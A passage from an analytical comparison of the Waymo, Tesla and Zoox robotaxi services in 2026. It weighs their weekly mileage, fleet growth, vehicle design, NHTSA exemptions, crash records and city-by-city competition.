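| Driverless miles in a week | 3.90 million (average for April to June) | 558,000 (best week up to mid-October) | No weekly figure |
| Passengers | About 640,000 paid rides a week in September | Apparently unpublished | Nearly 1 million riders in total by August, mostly free |
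| Service area | 50 square miles in Tampa | 25 to 45 square miles in Tampa in July | The Strip, downtown and the airport in Las Vegas |
| Hours | Round the clock in its older cities | 6 a.m. to midnight | 6 a.m. to 3 a.m. in Las Vegas |

The companies reported the mileage figures. Waymo's vehicle count comes from its recall filings, and its ride count is an estimate from California's data. Tesla's vehicle count is an estimate by Robotaxi Tracker, an outside site that combines public and crowd-sourced data (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). The Zoox fleet figure, from Particle News, is nine months old.

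Zoox had reported about 350,000 riders by March and nearly a million by August, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026). It therefore carried roughly 30,000 people a week between those months, about a twentieth of Waymo's weekly rides.

Tesla is the more serious challenger. Elon Musk said its race with Waymo "was never a real contest" after Tesla's driverless cars covered 438,000 miles in Austin in the week to 18 October. Waymo's weekly average there was 406,000 miles, but Lambert points out that this figure is for April to June. Tesla may well have overtaken Waymo in Austin, but figures from different periods can't confirm it. Nationally, Waymo drove about seven times as far as Tesla, and its Phoenix, Bay Area and Los Angeles fleets each drove more miles than all of Tesla's combined.

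The ratio had been far larger in the summer. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's total rose from 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July to over a million on 3 September. That is roughly 100,000 miles a week, and Waymo's spring average was 39 times as high.

But the gap in miles between Waymo and Tesla may have widened. By mid-October Tesla was driving about 450,000 more miles a week than in the summer. If Waymo's national mileage grew by the same 18% as its California mileage between the second and third quarters, Waymo added about 700,000 miles a week.

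On 2 December, Tesla announced a total of 10 million "autonomous miles" without saying whether they included supervised driving. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese summary of Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, Tesla had reported 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) up to 18 October. If the two totals measure the same thing, Tesla averaged just over a million miles a week between those dates, nearly twice its previous best week. Waymo's lead would then have fallen to about four to one. If the new total includes supervised miles, the lead could still be much larger.

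Service area is a poor measure of a robotaxi service's size without the number of cars. According to *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla enlarged its Houston zone in October but had only 34 cars to cover it.

### Tesla's case for cameras and mass production

Tesla's robotaxis in Tampa are Model Ys, which it also sells to ordinary drivers, and they rely on cameras without lidar or radar. The company reasons that people drive using their eyes, so a car should be able to drive with cameras. Gomez reports that in 2019 Musk called lidar "expensive and unnecessary."

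The newer Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Its price is $30,000, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *Self-driving & robotaxis*. In the worked example of Waymo's costs, replacing a $100,000 vehicle with a $30,000 one would save about $47 a day, or $2.35 a ride at 20 rides a day.

Tesla would need that saving at its summer fares in Tampa, which were $3.25 plus $1 a mile. A 4.25-mile trip, the average for Waymo's passengers in California, would cost $7.50. At that fare, with the example's other costs unchanged, even a $30,000 car would have to give about 21 rides a day to break even. Tampa does not yet have Cybercabs.

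Critics of Tesla's reliance on cameras usually point out that they can fail in heavy rain or glare, a concern during Tampa's summer storms. But Waymo's extra sensors did not prevent some of its worst faults. Its cars detected the floodwater in San Antonio and recognized the stopped school buses, but drove on. Tesla can fairly argue that good decisions matter as much as good sensors, but its cars have less information to act on when their cameras can't see well.

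Tesla's best argument is that it could grow quickly, because it already builds cars in large numbers. In July, Wells Fargo analyst Colin Langan asked why the robotaxi fleet was "still in the dozens". Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, replied that even a few vehicles could cover a lot of miles and that growth was in the early part of an exponential curve, according to Live in the Future. If Robotaxi Tracker's figure is right and most of those cars now drive unsupervised, Tesla has since added more than 200 cars a month, about twice Waymo's recent pace.

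So far, much of this growth has been in Austin, which provided 438,000 of the 558,000 miles (78%) in Tesla's best week. Tesla's other cities, including Tampa, together provided about 120,000. Most of its robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states, so its growth there is weak evidence of how quickly it could expand in California.

A fast-growing fleet also needs people to help cars that get stuck. Musk told shareholders in early December that staff drive stuck Cybercabs remotely, according to the same digest. Waymo's staff give their cars advice instead. Remote driving can clear a blocked street sooner, but it depends much more on a good connection and a quick human response.

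### Zoox's case for a vehicle without controls

Zoox designed its vehicle as a robotaxi from the start. It has two rows of seats facing each other and no place for a driver. Like Waymo, it uses cameras, lidar and radar. The vehicle can reach 75 mph but typically stays at or below 45, according to Briefly's *Zoox is bringing its robotaxis to Austin and Miami*.

NHTSA gave Zoox permission to operate without controls in two stages. In August 2025, the agency let it demonstrate the vehicles on public roads, which allowed free rides. In July 2026, NHTSA granted the exemption that Zoox needed to charge fares. Roy (2026), in *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, gives the terms:

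- Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years.
- It cannot sell them to the public.
- It has to send NHTSA extra reports, including on crashes and on vehicles that stop inappropriately in the road.
- NHTSA can adjust the conditions according to how the vehicles behave.

Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, said the vehicle's systems exceeded the standards' requirements, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". The exemption is therefore stronger evidence about the vehicle's equipment than about how well its software drives. The reports on stopping could eventually provide a regular count of how often robotaxis block the road, which is missing for Waymo.

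Designing the whole vehicle could make Zoox more profitable in the long run, but it also gives the company more to get right, as Axios notes. Waymo can buy a van from Zeekr and concentrate on the driving system, whereas Zoox has to develop the vehicle, build it in its own factory in Hayward, California, and convince regulators that it is safe without manual controls.

A vehicle without a steering wheel is also harder to move at an emergency scene. A police officer got into the Waymo in Austin and drove it out of the way, but nobody could do that with a Zoox or a Cybercab, so someone would have to move it remotely or tow it.

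The exemption allowed Zoox to do what Waymo could already do with ordinary vehicles, and Zoox's fleet was far below the new limit. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) therefore gave the exemption too much weight when it suggested that the government had picked a favourite.

The need for exemptions may be temporary. NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for driverless cars to have steering wheels and manual brake pedals, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon's Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026). That would help Zoox grow beyond its cap. It would also help Tesla, which already runs the Cybercab in Austin and Dallas, and Musk plans a Model Y without a wheel or pedals. It is unclear what federal clearance Tesla relies on for the Cybercab.

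### What the crash records show

IIHS noted in July that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage, so nobody could calculate a crash rate for Tesla or Zoox. Tesla has since started publishing weekly figures, and Zoox gives occasional totals.

Tesla's early record looks poor. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) counted 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, when the cars had safety monitors. It compared this with one police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles for human drivers, which made Tesla's crash rate look almost nine times as high.

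The comparison is unfair because the federal count includes minor collisions. The insurance institute's sample works out to one reported Waymo crash every 134,000 miles, so the same method would make Waymo appear to crash nearly four times as often as human drivers.

Tesla's raw crash rate was more than twice Waymo's, even with someone in the car to prevent crashes. This comparison is more worrying, but it is rough because Tesla's mileage was an estimate and the two companies drove in different places.

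Unlike Waymo and Zoox, Tesla redacted its descriptions of its early crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders could not judge how serious the crashes were. It also took five months to update one report to show that the crash had caused minor injuries and a hospital visit. Tesla seems to have become more open since then, as EVwire could summarize two of its crashes from summer 2026. In both, another driver caused the collision while the Tesla was stationary.

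Tesla's reported record without monitors is much better. In July, the company claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). That is too few miles to show much, because at the human benchmark rate in Waymo's analysis, people would average 1.4 injury crashes over the same distance and have none about a quarter of the time.

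The October report is stronger evidence. Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over 3.1 million miles. It estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance. If the true average were nine, the chance of no injury crashes would be e^(−9), or about 1 in 8,000.

Luck therefore can't explain the result, but differences in what was counted might. Tesla may define an injury more narrowly than the police do, or the figure for human drivers may include harder roads and the hours after midnight, when Tesla's robotaxis don't run. No outside researcher seems to have checked Tesla's record as thoroughly as the insurance institute checked Waymo's.

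Tesla's clean record also doesn't show that its cars drive better than Waymo's. At Waymo's own rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would average about two in 3.1 million miles and would have none roughly one time in eight.

Later reports are less favorable to Tesla. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the Cybercab was in eight crashes in the two months after its Austin launch. Four happened in driverless service, at about 5 mph or less. The two with reported injuries happened at higher speeds during tests with a driver, so they would not count against the driverless service. Motorhead (2026) argues in a blog post critical of Tesla, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, that robotaxi crashes are rising faster than mileage. With so few crashes, a handful of minor ones could produce that pattern.

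The data on Zoox lack a count of injury crashes to set against its mileage. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 11 injury crashes over 3 million miles, so a careful count could already show whether Zoox does much better, though it could not show anything useful about deaths.

### Who operates in the four cities

Tesla began public service in Tampa more than a month before Waymo. FOX 13's *Tesla Robotaxi launches driverless ride service in Tampa* describes a zone around downtown that included Ybor City, Tampa Heights and West Tampa but left out South Tampa, the airport and most suburbs. Waymo therefore started with a somewhat larger area. Neither company served the airport in the summer, though Waymo was negotiating with it and Tesla had not started talks.

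Waymo also has looser passenger limits than Tesla. It can carry four people to Tesla's three, and it accepts young children in a suitable seat, while Tesla bars anyone under eight. Teenagers can now ride alone in a Waymo but need an adult in a Tesla. Tesla is probably cheaper, at least at its summer fares.

Florida's light regulation made it easier for Waymo to open in Tampa, but it also let Tesla open there first with a less established system.

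Las Vegas is more crowded:

| Company | Driverless service in early December | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox | Public since September 2025, paid since 10 August 2026 | The Strip, downtown, the Arts District and the airport |
| Waymo | Public since 14 September 2026 | The Strip, surrounding areas and the airport |
| Motional | Since 2 December 2026, through Uber | The Strip, downtown and Town Square |
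| Tesla | Apparently not yet open | |

Zoox began airport rides in Las Vegas on 3 September, before Waymo had public riders there, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026). It added downtown and the Arts District in November and extended its hours to 3 a.m., according to The Las Vegas Focal's *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026). Its fares are similar to "comfort" fares on other ride-hailing services, with extra fees at the airport and busy places such as the Sphere.

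Tesla's permit allows 5,000 cars, five times as many as Waymo's, but Tesla was still only planning a commercial service, according to Modern Robotics' *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026). That article wrongly says Waymo was only planning one too, but its claim about Tesla fits with The Las Vegas Focal's *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026), which leaves Tesla out when it names Motional's competitors.

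The Uber app may be the bigger threat to Waymo in Las Vegas. Zoox joined the app on 16 November, so someone who orders an ordinary UberX may now get a Zoox or a Motional car without needing a separate app or joining a waitlist. Uber and Zoox also have a deal to serve MGM Resorts' properties, including better signs and pick-up points, according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026). In Las Vegas, Waymo has to attract riders to its own app. It offers rides through Uber in Austin and Atlanta, but that agreement ends in January 2028.

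Motional also shows that a company can fall far behind and return. It lost the backing of one of its two founding companies in 2024 and cut about 40% of its staff, but Hyundai kept it going with another $1 billion. Hyundai now owns most of Motional and also supplies cars to Waymo, Motional's competitor.

Waymo appears to have no driverless competitor in San Diego or Denver. Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami, and plans to open in Los Angeles next. In July, Tesla ran driverless cars in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Tampa and Orlando. The seventh city in its October report was presumably in California, since the report covered that state as well as Texas and Florida. It is unclear which city that was or whether Tesla's cars there drove without a person aboard, but there is no sign of a public Tesla service in San Diego.

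Waymo's position is probably more secure in San Diego than in Denver, because California's permit requirements would slow a newcomer. Tesla could enter Denver more quickly under Colorado's lighter rules, but its cars, which lack lidar and radar, would face the same winter as Waymo's.

### What could narrow or widen the gap

Tesla next plans to start Cybercab service in Miami on 10 December. Strong growth outside Austin would be a bigger change, particularly if Tesla put hundreds of cars in Tampa or began using its Nevada permit. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) reports that the company also hopes to deliver Cybercabs to private customers by the end of 2026. Dow objects that buyers would have no way to use them. Musk has acknowledged that the lack of a steering wheel and pedals is slowing sales.

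A serious crash could set Tesla back sharply. "If we injure even one person, it will be worldwide headline news," Musk said in the summer, adding that regulators would immediately clamp down. Waymo has a much longer record to weigh against a bad crash, but a fault in its software can affect over 4,000 cars. Its freeway ban in California already gives competitors a chance to win longer trips.

Waymo could widen the gap by opening Denver and Las Vegas to everyone and by adding cars much faster. If it reached its goal of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, Tesla would need about 15 times its current fleet to match it. Zoox could not do so under its present exemption, which allows at most 5,000 vehicles over two years.

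Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so its figures for October to December should appear around the end of March 2027. Until then, it won't be possible to check whether Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin during the week Musk celebrated.
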